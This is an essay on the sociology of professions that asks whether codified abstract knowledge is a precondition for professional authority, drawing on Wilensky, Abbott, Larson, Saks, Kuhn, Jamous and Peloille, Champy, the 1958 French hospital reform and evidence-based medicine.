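# Codified Abstract Knowledge as a Precondition for Professional Authority

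## The claim that professions need codified abstract knowledge

A profession is an occupation, such as medicine or law, whose members have a recognised right to judge a kind of work and, often, to decide who else may do it. Sociologists call that right professional authority, and they have argued about its source since the middle of the twentieth century. One long-standing answer is that doctors and lawyers have authority because they have mastered a stable set of general concepts, which they have written down and can teach, and which other people lack. The question also matters in practice, because anyone who proposes to license a new occupation, as some people now do for AI safety engineers, has to say what the exam would contain.

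### The terms, at a pharmacy counter

A customer collecting simvastatin, a common cholesterol drug, mentions that he drinks grapefruit juice at breakfast, and the pharmacist tells him to stop. She holds a licence, the legal permission she needs to dispense the drug. She may also hold a certification, for example in the care of older patients. The certification shows that she met a standard, but colleagues without it may serve the same people.

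A drug's leaflet may carry a warning about grapefruit. The warning is codified knowledge, meaning a rule that can be taught and tested. A pharmacist also knows why the rule holds. An enzyme in the gut wall breaks down much of the drug before it reaches the blood, and grapefruit juice blocks the enzyme, so more of the drug gets through. This is abstract knowledge, meaning general concepts that a practitioner uses to reason about new cases. It lets the pharmacist suspect trouble from a new drug that no leaflet yet links to grapefruit. She may also suspect, from the way a patient talks, that he has not been taking his tablets, yet be unable to tell a trainee how she knew. The sociologists Collins and Evans, in *Rethinking Expertise*, use the term tacit knowledge for what we know but cannot explain.

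Writers on the professions often conflate codified knowledge with abstract knowledge. The leaflet is codified but hardly abstract. The account of the enzyme is abstract and also codified, since any pharmacology textbook contains it. An occupation can have a great deal of written procedure and very little theory. Its body of knowledge, the agreed written account of what a competent practitioner must know, normally mixes the two and either leaves out tacit knowledge or tries to record some of it. In *The Professions as Knowledge Exchange Systems*, Boyce treats recording it as one of the main jobs of professional organisations, which codify esoteric knowledge that is partly tacit and partly embedded in routines. If he is right, professions produce codified knowledge as well as start from it, which complicates calling it a "precondition".

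Smeby (2014), in *Professional Knowledge and Expertise*, points out that two literatures disagree about how much codified knowledge contributes to good work. Sociologists of the professions stress abstract knowledge from higher education, while researchers who study expertise find that practical training and tacit knowledge matter most. Smeby argues that explicit knowledge helps practitioners cope with uncertain science, their own biases and the ambiguities of dealing with clients, but never removes any of these.

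### Neither too vague nor too narrow

Early theorists made knowledge part of the definition of a profession. The first criterion in the encyclopedia article *Professions*, for example, is formal technical training, with some institutional way of checking both the training and the competence of those who complete it. The trained person must master a general intellectual tradition, be able to use it, and work under some arrangement that keeps its use socially responsible. Saks recounts in *Defining a Profession* that other writers of the 1950s and 1960s compiled similar lists of traits. One of them, Greenwood, required a profession to have a body of theory built from abstract propositions (1957).

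The lists rested on the idea of an exchange. The philosopher Donald Schön, whom *Sycophantry Masquerading as Bargains* quotes, described it as a grant from society. Professionals offer access to extraordinary knowledge, and in return they get autonomy, control over their field and the power to decide who may join. Critics such as C. Wright Mills thought much of this knowledge was mystification that served monopoly.

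In *The Professionalization of Everyone?*, the American sociologist Harold Wilensky (1964) argued against the popular idea that nearly every occupation was becoming a profession. He examined the histories of eighteen occupations and found a typical order of events: people begin to do the work full time, someone founds a training school, practitioners form an association, the association campaigns for legal protection, and a formal code of ethics follows. He concluded that very few occupations would ever reach the authority of the established professions, partly because of the character of their knowledge. Doctrine that is too general and vague, or too narrow and specific, is a weak base for exclusive control of a kind of work.

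Wilensky (1980), in *This Week's Citation Classic*, returned to the point and gave the reasons. Laymen are already familiar with vague knowledge, so they see no cause to defer. Narrow knowledge is easy to program, so others can take it over. In between lies knowledge that demands long training, some of it from books and demonstrations and some from supervised practice, and that "persuades the public of the mystery of the craft". He considered this the most original thing in the article and was surprised that other scholars mostly cited him for something else. (The French sociologists Jamous and Peloille expressed a similar balance as a ratio of indeterminacy, the part of the work that escapes rules, to technicality, the part that rules can carry.)

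A licensing exam can test whatever knowledge practitioners have made explicit. But on Wilensky's account, an occupation that made all its knowledge explicit would risk losing work to lower-paid workers, because knowledge that is easy to test is also easy to pass on to them.

His own list of professions, which *Notes on Professionalism* (2014) reproduces, only partly fits the theory. It begins with law, the clergy and university teaching, which he treats as solidly established since the late Middle Ages. But it also includes the officers of Europe's standing armies, whose professionalism he traces to brotherhood and codes of honour, without mentioning theory. The clergy also fit poorly, since according to the encyclopedia article their authority rests less on intellectual competence than on the religious tradition itself. He counts pharmacists, who needed a licence to work, as borderline cases,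 along with nurses and librarians. He places public relations, advertising and funeral directing among the occupations whose claim to be professions nobody else accepts.

Randall Collins, a sociologist critical of professional privilege, shifted the argument from practitioners' knowledge to clients' ability to judge their work. In *The Credential Society* (1979), he accepted that a strong profession needs a real, teachable skill that gets results. But if the results are too dependable, he argued, outsiders can judge the work by its outcome and need not defer to the practitioner. A householder, for example, can tell as well as a plumber whether a burst pipe has stopped leaking. A skill that rarely works cannot support a strong profession either, because nobody has grounds to trust it.

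Collins's version implies that the occupations best placed to win authority are those in which good and bad practitioners are hard to tell apart by their results. It is also hardest in those occupations to show that an exam picks the right people.

### Abstraction as a weapon

Wilensky and Randall Collins mostly considered one occupation at a time. Andrew Abbott thought this missed the main point, that occupations compete with each other for work. His 1988 book *The System of Professions*, which became the central work in the field, divides professional work into diagnosis, inference and treatment, all three supported by academic knowledge. Doctors and clergy, or lawyers and accountants, compete for the right to apply these to a given kind of problem, and he calls that right jurisdiction.

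*The professions as an object of study* quotes at length a passage in which Abbott argues that abstraction decides how well an occupation can compete. He concedes that any occupation can get a licence, as beauticians have, or write a code of ethics, as estate agents have. But he argues that only a system of abstractions lets an occupation redefine its problems, defend them against interlopers and take over new ones. His examples are alcoholism, mental illness, hyperactivity in children and obesity, which medicine had recently taken over.

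It helps to follow one of these through. While people regard heavy drinking as a vice, it belongs to clergymen and magistrates. Medicine has a general concept of disease, with causes, a course and a treatment. Once doctors describe the drinking in those terms, and enough of the public accepts the description, the drinker becomes a patient and the clergyman an amateur. A beautician may know a great deal about dyes and skin, but she has no general theory under which somebody else's problem would turn out to have been a beauty problem all along. (Abbott's longest example, the contest over people's "personal problems", belongs to the history of psychotherapy.)

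Codification does not create professional authority here, and it can weaken it. A review of the book, also called *The system of professions*, gives the example of library cataloguing, once an esoteric skill. After librarians codified it, the work moved down to a lower, clerical layer of the occupation. This is an example of knowledge that is, in Wilensky's phrase, "too narrow". An employer can give a clerk a set of rules that stands on its own, without the theory that generated it.

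Abbott was also wary of assuming that academic knowledge improves practice. He thought its use was more symbolic than practical. The public assumes that a profession's daily work draws directly on its prestigious theory, and infers that the work must be good. That inference may be correct in a particular field, but it needs to be checked against evidence from that field.

Abbott's theory is hard to test for two reasons. First, it is circular. The review quotes him as saying, "My theory of professional development thus creates my definition of professions", by which he means that an occupation counts as a profession if it uses abstract knowledge to annex new areas. On this definition, every profession has abstract knowledge, so no historical case could refute the claim. A fair test has to identify professional authority by some other mark, such as a recognised right to judge the work or to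 exclude people from it, and then check what knowledge was there. Second, as the reviewer points out, Abbott does not weight his many variables. The theory can therefore be used to predict where occupations are likely to fight, but not who will win.

### Standardised knowledge and the market

In *The Rise of Professionalism* (1977), Magali Sarfatti Larson described professions as projects to create and control a market. A lawyer sells a service that the client cannot inspect beforehand and can barely assess afterwards. To sell it at a good price, lawyers have to make it recognisably distinct from, and better than, what unqualified competitors offer, and they can do that only by standardising the people who supply it. Larson called this the production of producers. Shared, written, formal knowledge makes it possible, since many schools can then turn out similar graduates. It also unites the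 occupation, because practitioners who have learned the same things have something in common to defend.

In *Professions Today*, Larson returns to her 1977 book forty years later and identifies her mistakes. She still holds that professionals needed certified knowledge to present themselves to the public, but she denies that it was ever sufficient. Knowledge of any kind, abstract or empirical, never by itself established the superiority of those who had it over their rivals, even less knowledgeable ones. Professionals also had to persuade the state, which had its own reasons for acting. She now thinks that she took professional unity for granted in 1977, when people had to work hard to create it in each case.

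She also faults the book for covering only England and the United States, where the state was comparatively passive. On the European continent, the state often acted first. She cites Matthew Ramsey's comparative research on medical monopoly, which showed that a strong state could give a profession privileges and power before the profession had demonstrated any technical superiority. German governments set and ran strict examinations because they wanted better administrators. The professionals did not control these exams, though the proof of expertise later freed them from powerful patrons. Law won its independence from the church in the fourteenth century, but according to Larson it did not acquire a stable link with training and examinations until the nineteenth. Lawyers therefore had a learned tradition and professional standing for about five hundred years without the exam system that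 now seems to define a profession.

### Authority without the knowledge

Saks goes further than Larson and denies that knowledge is indispensable. Like other neo-Weberians in this field, he defines a profession by exclusion. The state sanctions a legal boundary, usually with a register, that separates insiders from outsiders. An occupation may well need to show some certified expertise when it campaigns for such a boundary, but Saks regards this display as part of the campaign and does not assume that there is much expertise behind it.

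Saks offers three cases, which do not all prove the same thing. In 1970, Eliot Freidson compared pharmacists and optometrists in the United States, who had similar training and specialisation but different legal powers to diagnose and prescribe. In England, herbalists and acupuncturists had equivalent expertise, and the acupuncturists were arguably better organised. Yet when Saks wrote, the government had earmarked only the herbalists for statutory regulation, because it saw a greater need to protect the public in their case. Both comparisons show that equal knowledge can lead to unequal authority, so knowledge is not sufficient for authority, as Larson grants. They leave open whether an occupation could have gained authority without any such knowledge.

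British medicine bears on whether professions need codified knowledge. According to Saks, it professionalised in 1858, before asepsis, anaesthesia and effective medical knowledge. He is slightly off about anaesthesia, since British surgeons had used ether and chloroform for a decade, but he is right that doctors in 1858 could cure little. However, the Medical Act of that year left unregistered healers free to practise, so it resembled a state-backed certification more than a licence. The doctors on the register also had diplomas, textbooks and examinations, so their knowledge was codified even though much of it was wrong or useless.

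### Three claims in one

Splitting the claim into three separate claims makes the disagreement between Larson and Saks easier to settle, because a fact can disprove one without disproving the others.

One version of the claim is that no occupation wins authority without already having a body of codified abstract knowledge. A single clear case of an occupation winning authority first would refute it. British doctors in 1858 are such a case if the knowledge has to work, but probably not if it only has to be written, teachable and more or less agreed. Wilensky's army officers look more damaging to the claim, since he explains their standing without appealing to doctrine. The claim is easier to defend if the knowledge may be false so long as it is shared, but this reading is much less flattering to professions because astrology would also meet the requirement.

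A second claim, which Abbott addresses, is that professions need abstract knowledge to keep their authority once rivals appear. A counterexample would be an occupation that kept its work for generations, against serious competitors, through craft skill, reputation or legal protection alone. Beauticians come close. They may never take over a new kind of problem, but if licensing keeps unlicensed competitors out for long enough, they have kept their existing work. The history of library cataloguing shows that written rules are not enough to keep work and may help to lose it, but this is consistent with abstract theory being necessary.

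The remaining claim is that a licence is justified only if the occupation has codified knowledge, although some occupations may have been licensed without it in the past. The argument is that a licence takes away some people's right to work and some customers' choice, so it needs a reason, and the usual reason is that it protects the public from incompetent practitioners. It can do so only if it separates the competent from the rest, which requires an exam. An exam requires answers that examiners agree on, and agreed answers require codified knowledge.

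The argument from codified knowledge to licensing can fail in two ways. First, another method, such as years of supervised practice or an inspection of past work, might sort people well enough that a written body of knowledge is unnecessary. Second, the knowledge and the exam might both exist, but people who pass might do no better work than those who fail, in which case the licence would still lack its justification. The fact that beauticians have licences is not evidence for or against the claim, since it shows only that legislators grant them.

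An occupation might win a licence with no settled knowledge, acquire the knowledge decades later, and end up with an exam that sorts people very well. To a historian, this would be evidence against the claim that occupations need codified knowledge to win authority, but it would be irrelevant to an official deciding today whether to keep the licence.

### Kuhn on paradigms and textbooks

All three claims depend on the idea that practitioners agree about something. The best-known account of such agreement comes from Thomas Kuhn, a physicist who became a historian of science. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), he used the word "paradigm" for a scientific achievement, such as Newton's mechanics, that a whole community accepts for a time as its model of a problem worth solving and of a good solution. Researchers who share a paradigm stop arguing about foundations and work on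 the puzzles it leaves them. When a field has no paradigm, rival schools coexist, each with its own favourite facts and methods, and every author has to rebuild the field from its foundations. Kuhn's example was electricity in the first half of the eighteenth century, when there were nearly as many views of its nature as there were important experimenters. A field is preparadigmatic when its researchers share no basic theory, methods or standard for a good solution.

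Textbooks pass on the paradigm by setting out the accepted theory, showing its successful applications, and giving students exercises that resemble the solved examples. Natural science students work from them for years before they read much original research. Kuhn considered this education narrow and rigid, and thought it prepared people very well for normal research. When a revolution overturns the paradigm, scientists rewrite the textbooks, and the new editions make the past look like steady progress toward the present view.

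Kuhn did not write about licensing, but his argument applies directly to examinations. A textbook problem has an answer that any competent marker will accept. In a preparadigmatic field, the examiner has to choose a school of thought before she can write the marking key, and a candidate may fail for having trained in a different one.

Kuhn's account allows a field to be a profession before it has a paradigm. He said that a scientific group usually founds its journals and societies and claims a place in the curriculum when it first receives a single paradigm, but he made an exception for medicine, technology and law. Those fields exist because of an outside social need, and people need treatment and legal help whether or not theorists agree. The exception covers most of the occupations that people have wanted to license. Kuhn also held, most fully in a 1969 postscript, that worked problems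 teach students to see a new situation as like one they have already solved. This ability is largely tacit, and the stated laws do not contain it. An exam can test some of it with unfamiliar problems, but not by asking for definitions.

### Four questions for any occupation

The claims become testable when one puts the same questions to every occupation, whether its members treat patients, write software or audit AI systems:

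1. What knowledge did the practitioners agree on?
2. Could anyone examine it?
3. Did it come before the authority or after?
4. Did anyone show that passing the exam goes with better work?

A thick handbook is weak evidence that a field agrees on its knowledge. A committee can publish a body of knowledge that half the field ignores, and a field can agree on its procedures while its theorists disagree. It helps to ask what the field agreed on (facts, methods, a standard for good work) and who dissented.

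Knowledge is examinable if independent markers would give the same answer the same grade. Agreement among practitioners about what counts as good work makes consistent grading easier but doesn't guarantee it. Surgeons, for example, may all recognise good operating technique and still be unable to test for it on paper.

Whether codification came before authority bears on the claim that an occupation needs codified knowledge to win authority. The dates of recognition by the public or employers and of legal protection both matter, because recognition can come centuries earlier, as it did for lawyers. Boyce's point about professional bodies also suggests that an occupation may gain authority first and then use it to settle what everyone in it must learn.

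Evidence that people who pass a licensing exam do better work is the hardest to get, partly because people who fail a compulsory exam do not go on to practise. Researchers therefore cannot compare the work of the two groups and have to use indirect comparisons, such as between high and low scorers among those who passed, or between places with and without a licensing law. Without even those comparisons, the link between passing and better work remains unproven, however hard the exam is.

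## French teaching hospitals and the ratio of indeterminacy to technicality

Haroun Jamous and Bernard Peloille developed their ratio from a quarrel among doctors. Their 1970 chapter, *Professions or Self-Perpetuating Systems? Changes in the French University-Hospital System*, examines the French government's 1958 reform of medical education. French law had reserved medicine for qualified practitioners since 1803, so nobody in the quarrel doubted that doctors should be licensed. They disagreed about which doctors should run the teaching hospitals, and underlying this was a disagreement about what a good doctor has to know. The case is therefore useful mainly for understanding what happens to authority inside an occupation once some members can write down what others claim to know by feel. It offers little evidence on whether an occupation needs codified knowledge to win authority from outsiders.

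### Hospital doctors and laboratory doctors

A French medical student of the 1950s who wanted a hospital career had to win a series of competitions, through which the hospitals chose their future elite in stages (Déplaude, *La fin de la sélection*, 2021). The first, the externat, gave the winners early medical responsibilities and a place on the duty rota, under the supervision of the internes (residents). Déplaude reports that about half of all students passed it in the late 1950s, some only after several attempts. After a year, externes, and only they, could sit the internat, the competition for the residents' posts in university-town hospitals where hospital careers began.

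Students who failed the externat could still qualify as doctors, but with much poorer practical training. This makes it hard to know whether the competitions picked the better doctors. Even if former externes did better work, the exam might have selected abler students, or the hospitals might have trained them better. Those who passed the exam also got the hospital training, so their later records could not separate the two explanations.

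The clinicians at the top of this ladder saw patients on the public wards in the morning and commonly kept a private practice in the afternoon. They also sat on the juries that chose their successors, hence the "self-perpetuating systems" of the chapter's title. They regarded medicine as an art learned at the bedside from its masters. Laboratory doctors, who had less standing in the hospitals, argued that a competent doctor should reason from biology and support a diagnosis with measurements that someone else could repeat. Both sides had studied the same anatomy and used most of the same names for diseases, so they shared a good deal of codified knowledge, but they disagreed about how much of a doctor's competence it accounted for.

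Jamous and Peloille concluded from this that people of low status, or on the edge of a powerful group, tend to promote technical reform, while the elite tends to resist it by asserting that the work depends on judgement (summarised in Traynor, 2009, *Indeterminacy and technicality revisited*). A young laboratory doctor, for example, has reason to favour blood tests. She cannot match a famous clinician's bedside reputation, but she may well win a disagreement over a diagnosis if a test settles it.

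The government settled the matter, at least on paper, with an ordinance of December 1958, which needed no vote in parliament. It joined the medical faculties to the big city hospitals and created full-time posts that combined patient care, teaching and research. Robert Debré, who led the reform, does not fit the generalisation about low-status reformers, since he was an eminent hospital paediatrician and his son Michel was the minister of justice. In his book about the reform, *Sociologie de la décision* (1969), Jamous credited the change to an active minority who had influence with politicians and could draw on the discontent of marginal groups.

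A year before the book, Jamous's *Eléments pour une théorie sociologique des décisions politiques* (1968) listed four conditions that he thought would predict when a reform would start, what form it would take and what it would contain: the state of the social system, the alternative on offer, the kind of demand behind that alternative, and the political circumstances. The laboratory doctors could supply an alternative and a demand for it, but not a sympathetic government, which they happened to get in 1958. This fits Larson's later observation that the state often acted first in continental Europe.

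The reform favoured clinical training as well as the laboratory. Drawing on Jamous's book, Hardy (2017), in *Forming a Medical Work-Object*, places Debré's plan to give new doctors a real practical education in hospitals at the core of the reform. According to Déplaude, the reformers worried about the clinical training of students who were not externes, and planned to hold lectures and practical classes inside the university hospitals. The reform thus extended the clinicians' kind of learning to students whom the clinicians' competitions had excluded.

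Still, the laboratory side gained influence in the following years. Chauvenet (1973), in *Idéologies et statuts professionnels chez les médecins hospitaliers*, described hospital doctors who increasingly depended on technical equipment and on colleagues in other specialties, had unequal power, and held the biological disciplines in high esteem. The posts lasted, and six decades later two government inspectors, Roussel and Siahmed (2018), were still proposing changes to them in *Les personnels enseignants et hospitaliers, 60 ans après l’ordonnance de 1958*.

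### The ratio and its dilemma

Jamous and Peloille divide the work of any occupation into technicality and indeterminacy. The dose of a drug per kilogram of body weight belongs to technicality, because people can pass it on as an explicit rule. Deciding that a frail patient is better off without the drug is an example of indeterminacy, since people credit the decision to the practitioner's judgement. The I/T ratio is indeterminacy divided by technicality, so a high ratio means a lot of judgement relative to explicit rules. As Traynor, Boland and Buus explain in *Autonomy, evidence and intuition* (2010), the two sociologists thought that a high ratio distinguishes professional work and leaves professionals with a dilemma about how to account for what they do.

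A ministry official might ask a senior physician how she knows that a patient has heart failure. She can answer with a list of rules: the patient is breathless, his ankles are swollen, she hears a certain sound in his chest, and a test result is above a certain threshold. The official can then look through her records for cases in which she ignored the list, and ask whether a nurse with the same list would cost less.

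The next time the official asks, the physician says that the list is only a beginning, and that it takes twenty years at the bedside to recognise the patients it misses. The official cannot audit that claim, but a rival can make it too. The herbalist down the road also has twenty years' experience and claims an even finer sense of his patients. To show that she outperforms him, the physician would have to name a result that both of them accept as success and predict when her treatment will achieve it, which takes her back to explicit rules. Traynor and colleagues argue that champions of indeterminacy risk losing control over their field along with the ability to make predictions within it.

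When nobody can state what good judgement consists of, a group has a reason to talk about its people instead of its knowledge. Its members can still say that those who trained under the right teachers at the right hospital have good judgement. Jamous and Peloille thought that emphasising indeterminacy let a profession stress the special social qualities of its members. A series of competitions with senior clinicians on the juries is a good way to select people with such qualities, though it may select for other things too.

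Larson argued that professionals must standardise their knowledge to sell their services, but she also drew on Jamous and Peloille to set a limit on how far they can do so. According to Peter Armstrong's *Professional Knowledge and Social Mobility* (1993), she held that outsiders can master the work if professionals codify too much of it. A monopoly therefore needs some knowledge that passes only through personal contact between senior and junior practitioners, much as an interne learned from his chief.

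The French case shows that codifying knowledge can move authority from one group to another within an occupation, which revises the simple claim that more codified knowledge brings an occupation more authority. Wilensky had already warned against knowledge that is too vague or too narrow, and Randall Collins against results that are too reliable, but both treated the occupation as a unit. A new laboratory test for heart failure, for example, may increase medicine's authority by adding to its body of knowledge, but it also weakens the physician known for detecting the condition by listening to the chest and strengthens the colleague who runs the laboratory.

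### An invented example

In an invented example, a sleep clinic employs doctors and technicians, and each job consists of ten tasks. The doctors do seven tasks by judgement and three by rule, a ratio of 7/3, or 2.33. The technicians do three by judgement and seven by rule, a ratio of 3/7, or 0.43. A committee then writes a manual that covers three of the judgement tasks in each job, including the doctors' task of choosing the starting pressure for a patient's breathing mask.

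| Stage | Doctors: judgement / rule | Doctors' ratio | Technicians: judgement / rule | Technicians' ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 7 / 3 | 2.33 | 3 / 7 | 0.43 |
| The manual covers three more tasks in each job | 4 / 6 | 0.67 | 0 / 10 | 0 |
| The technicians take over the doctors' three newly codified tasks | 4 / 3 | 1.33 | 0 / 13 | 0 |
| The doctors take on two new judgement tasks | 6 / 3 | 2.00 | 0 / 13 | 0 |

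The manual removes the same number of judgement tasks from each job. The doctors still have four tasks for which the manual is no use, but the technicians' whole job is now in the manual, so the clinic could train almost anyone to do it, or buy a machine.

At the third stage, the clinic lets the technicians set the masks. The doctors' ratio doubles from 0.67 to 1.33 because they do less routine work, although they exercise no more judgement than before. A profession can protect its ratio by delegating routine work, much as librarians did when clerical staff took over cataloguing.

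In the last stage, the manual creates two new tasks, deciding which patients it does not fit and settling what it should recommend when two studies disagree. If the doctors get both tasks, their ratio rises back to 2.00, close to where it started. David Armstrong (2007), in *Professionalism, Indeterminacy and the EBM Project*, argues that something like this happened when medicine tried to standardise treatment on the basis of trials. Indeterminacy moved into policy, where people argue over how to interpret the evidence, rather than shrinking. He also holds that professional power depends on who controls the indeterminacy. The invented clinic illustrates this, since the doctors' ratio would stay at 1.33 if a ministry committee took the two new tasks.

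### Why the ratio has no agreed unit

The example depends on a stipulated definition of a task. In a real clinic, one observer might count "interview the patient" as a single task, while another might count taking the medical history and discussing the patient's worries as two. The second observer would start the doctors at 8/3. Counting hours changes the ratio again. If the doctors' three rule-governed tasks fill thirty hours of a forty-hour week, their ratio is 10/30, or 0.33, and the job that requires the most judgement in the building looks routine. One could also weight tasks by what is at stake, since a single decision to operate may matter more than everything else a surgeon does that week. These measures can rank the same occupations differently, and nobody has given a convincing reason to prefer one of them.

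Even with an agreed unit, it would be hard to classify tasks as technical or indeterminate. A task may have a rule that every competent practitioner ignores, or it may look like pure judgement because nobody has yet tried to write it down. The answer also varies with the person doing the work, since a beginner may follow step by step a procedure that an expert performs without thinking. Practitioners are best able to classify the tasks, but they have an interest in the result.

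Hardy finds it hard to determine the exact proportion of theory to practice in French medical training, because medical schools and specialties all organise it differently, and settles for roughly equal amounts. The ratio of indeterminacy to technicality is harder to measure, because judgement does not appear on a timetable as theory and practice do. The ratio is safest to use for describing whether a given job has become more or less rule-governed over time.

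### Work, or talk about work

Atkinson, Reid and Sheldrake (1977) objected that Jamous and Peloille did not make clear whether they were measuring professional work or analysing the rhetoric of professionals, and this objection has persisted ever since. How professionals describe their work can differ from how they do it. A physician may credit instinct for a diagnosis she reached by checking the standard signs, or cite a guideline for a decision she made within ten seconds.

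If indeterminacy is a feature of the work, a licensing exam that tests only rules misses part of what makes a practitioner competent. If it is only something practitioners claim about their work, the exam can test competence fully, and those who complain that no test can capture their skill are defending a privilege.

One reply is to accept the objection and keep the concept as a theory of rhetoric. According to Traynor, who has applied it to the way nurses talk about their decisions, later writers found it more useful for studying professional ideology than for studying the content of work. If ministers and patients believe that medicine needs an experienced eye, doctors may gain authority from that belief whether or not it is true. But this reply gives up the original claim that professional work itself differs from other work. The theory is also incomplete as an account of how professionals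 talk. *Professional autonomy in 21st century healthcare*, another study of nurses, found that it did not explain the full range of what they said.

A bolder reply is that the uncertainty is real. In *The Evolution of Medical Uncertainty*, Renée Fox credits her teacher Talcott Parsons with the paradox that the great medical advances of the twentieth century helped to reveal how ignorant and mistaken doctors still are. A modern scan, for example, may find a small lump that would have gone unnoticed fifty years ago, and a doctor then has to decide whether to leave it alone. Rules and judgement can therefore grow together, but the ratio doesn't show this because 14/6 equals 7/3.

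Fox's point answers the suspicion that doctors invented the uncertainty, but it does not show that they judge well when they face it. A doctor may face an open question and still do worse than a crude rule would. The best way to answer Atkinson and his colleagues is to record how often practitioners appeal to judgement and, separately, to test how often the appeal was warranted by giving the same cases to people who have only the rules.

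### What employers want

The other standing objection comes from Marxist writers, among them the sociologist Paul Boreham (1983). Peter Armstrong cites him in connection with Terence Johnson's hypothesis that occupations in capitalist societies get support for their professional ambitions only so far as they serve the "global functions of capital", which roughly means directing and supervising business for its owners. If Johnson is right, the mix of rules and judgement explains rather little. A childminder makes dozens of decisions a day that no manual covers, yet she has hardly any professional authority. On this view, that is because no powerful employer or state has a reason to back her.

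This objection to the ratio as a complete theory of authority seems to me hard to answer. The 1958 ordinance supports it, since the laboratory doctors needed the backing of a government.

It is weaker as a reason to drop the ratio, because an employer who wants a service still has to choose between hiring professionals and training clerks.

Armstrong's own study of British cost accountants illustrates this, although he explains their history mainly through status and credibility with managers. In 1945 the Institute of Cost and Works Accountants had 1,686 members. Most held fairly junior jobs in industry, and the typical member had qualified at night classes while doing clerical work. They specialised in techniques such as standard costing, which sets in advance what each factory operation should cost. The chartered accountants of England and Wales numbered 13,415 and had far more prestige.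 They trained through a long pupillage in a partnership, which their families had to be able to afford.

Over the following decades, the cost accountants' institute rewrote its examination syllabus to cover the work of senior managers, such as deciding on investments and takeovers. By 1989 it had 29,422 members, some of them in senior management. But its knowledge had become much less distinctive, and its members now had to compete with many business graduates.

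Employers' wishes clearly shaped the syllabus, as Johnson's hypothesis implies. The members also faced both halves of the dilemma. They stayed subordinate while their knowledge consisted of costing techniques, and once they claimed general business judgement, other people could claim it too. The institute tried to separate the techniques from the judgement by creating an elite grade with its own exam, but this failed because the exam threatened the standing of existing senior members.

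### Champy on judgement under uncertainty

Jamous and Peloille argue that an elite stresses judgement because doing so protects it. In *What Are the Issues of Focusing on Irreducible Uncertainties in Professional Work?* (2018), Florent Champy gives a less suspicious explanation, that some work cannot be done well without judgement. He borrows Aristotle's concept of phronesis, or practical wisdom, which draws on science but is needed when a situation is so singular and complex that neither rules nor science can settle what to do.

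When a patient has two illnesses whose treatments conflict, lives alone and forgets his tablets, his doctor has to choose a treatment without knowing how well it will work. She may also have to decide whether a longer life or a more comfortable one comes first. Champy treats arguments about the aims of the work and their order of priority as the mark of what he calls prudential professions, such as medicine, teaching and architecture. These arguments are mostly absent from more purely technical crafts.

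From this, Champy builds an explanation of legal protection that addresses a gap in Abbott's theory. Abbott thought that effectiveness decides in the long run which occupation gets which work. It prevails in the workplace within two or three years, in public opinion within ten or twenty, and in the law within twenty to fifty. Champy asks why anyone would then seek legal protection. By the time the legislature acts, the most effective occupation has already won the work, and a legal boundary can only freeze a division of labour that may be out of date. Many artisans keep their trades without one. He argues that protection makes sense only where clients find it very hard to tell who is competent, as is typical when the quality of work is a matter of judgement. On his account, the uncertainty of the work creates the need for legal protection, and the science may come later.

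His main historical evidence is American medicine, which gained its first protections while medical science was still at an early stage. He also points to how professions taught. Law students learned by working out how an abstract rule applied to a messy dispute, and William Osler, who shaped medical teaching at Johns Hopkins University, wanted "no teaching without a patient for a text".

Champy has difficulty with his third example, social work. In 1915 Abraham Flexner, an American education reformer, argued that social work lacked the basic attributes of a profession. Mary Richmond answered in a 1922 book on casework, which based social work's claim to professional status on the complexity of clients' lives and made no substantial appeal to scientific knowledge. Champy reads this as a sign of how far the idea of practical wisdom had spread, but he concedes that the bid for recognition failed.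 Social workers faced as much uncertainty as anyone, so uncertainty cannot have been enough to win recognition. The dilemma explains the failure better, because people who appeal only to judgement cannot show that they do better than a sensible layperson.

Champy is more convincing on how rules can affect the work. He studied French public architecture competitions. In the 1980s and early 1990s, juries discussed the entries at length and accepted that no single scale could rank them, since one building might function better and another look better. By the early 2000s, technical committees were measuring the difference between the floor areas in each design and those in the brief. Juries had shorter discussions, and some chairmen reminded their colleagues to be as objective as possible. Jamous and Peloille would look for whoever gained from the change, perhaps officials who could check a floor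 area without an architect's help. They may be right, and so may Champy, who objects that a floor area reveals little about whether a building is any good.

Champy does not need to claim that professionals always use their freedom well. The editorial *Complexity, Routines, and Reflexivity in Professional Work*, which sets out the same theory, grants that they sometimes misuse it and that a rule can improve their work, as when doctors must obtain a patient's informed consent. But the more complicated cases are, the more often one will arise that nobody foresaw when writing the rule. Researchers can use such cases to test the two explanations. If judgement is mostly a cover for privilege, a good rule should do as well as the experts even in complicated cases, whereas if Champy is right, it should do worse.

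Practical wisdom is hard to examine. The editorial names five conditions for it: an overall view of the case, attention to small signs that the case is harder than it looks, enough time to deliberate, the ability to weigh the aims of the work as well as the means, and the freedom to drop the usual solution when it does not fit. An examiner could test the first two with a realistic case. Time and freedom depend largely on the workplace, so an exam cannot show whether a candidate will have them. Weighing aims is the hardest to mark, since two good doctors may rank comfort and survival differently without either being wrong.

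When Hardy wrote, more than fifty years after a reform built around bedside training, two exams sorted French medical students, one at the end of the first year and one at the end of the sixth. Both tested only theory. Hospitals certified students' internships without grading them, so work on the wards did not count towards the ranking that decided who could choose which specialty and where. Hardy puts this down to the exams' main purpose, which was to rank thousands of students.

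The pass mark at the end of the first year did not represent a fixed level of competence either. The number of places fell from over 12,000 when the competition began in 1972 to 3,500 in the early 1990s, then rose to more than 7,000, so the same answers could pass in one decade and fail in another. Many doctors said they had only really learned their trade afterwards, as residents.

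## Evidence-based medicine and the codifying of clinical judgement

If Jamous and Peloille are right that doctors owe their authority to the part of their work that escapes rules, then writing rules for that part should reduce their authority. Nobody could test this prediction properly in 1970, but since the early 1990s doctors themselves have provided something close to a test. The advocates of evidence-based medicine urged colleagues to choose treatments by the results of clinical research, above all randomised trials, and to rely less on habit, seniority and theories of how the body works. Researchers ran many more trials, reviewers pooled the results, and committees turned them into guidelines that recommend what to do for a given kind of patient.

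French and British doctors had been legally recognised for well over a century by then, so the case can show what happens to an occupation's existing authority when its members codify more of the work, but not whether an occupation needs codified knowledge to win authority.

### From a trial to a rule

For decades, many hospitals gave corticosteroids to patients with serious head injuries. The reasoning was sensible, since swelling inside the skull can kill and steroids reduce some kinds of swelling. The CRASH trial randomly assigned 10,008 adults with head injuries to receive either a steroid or a placebo. Its results, published in 2004, showed that about 21 per cent of the steroid group had died within two weeks, against 18 per cent of the placebo group. Because chance decided who got the drug, doctors could not have caused the difference by giving it to the sickest patients.

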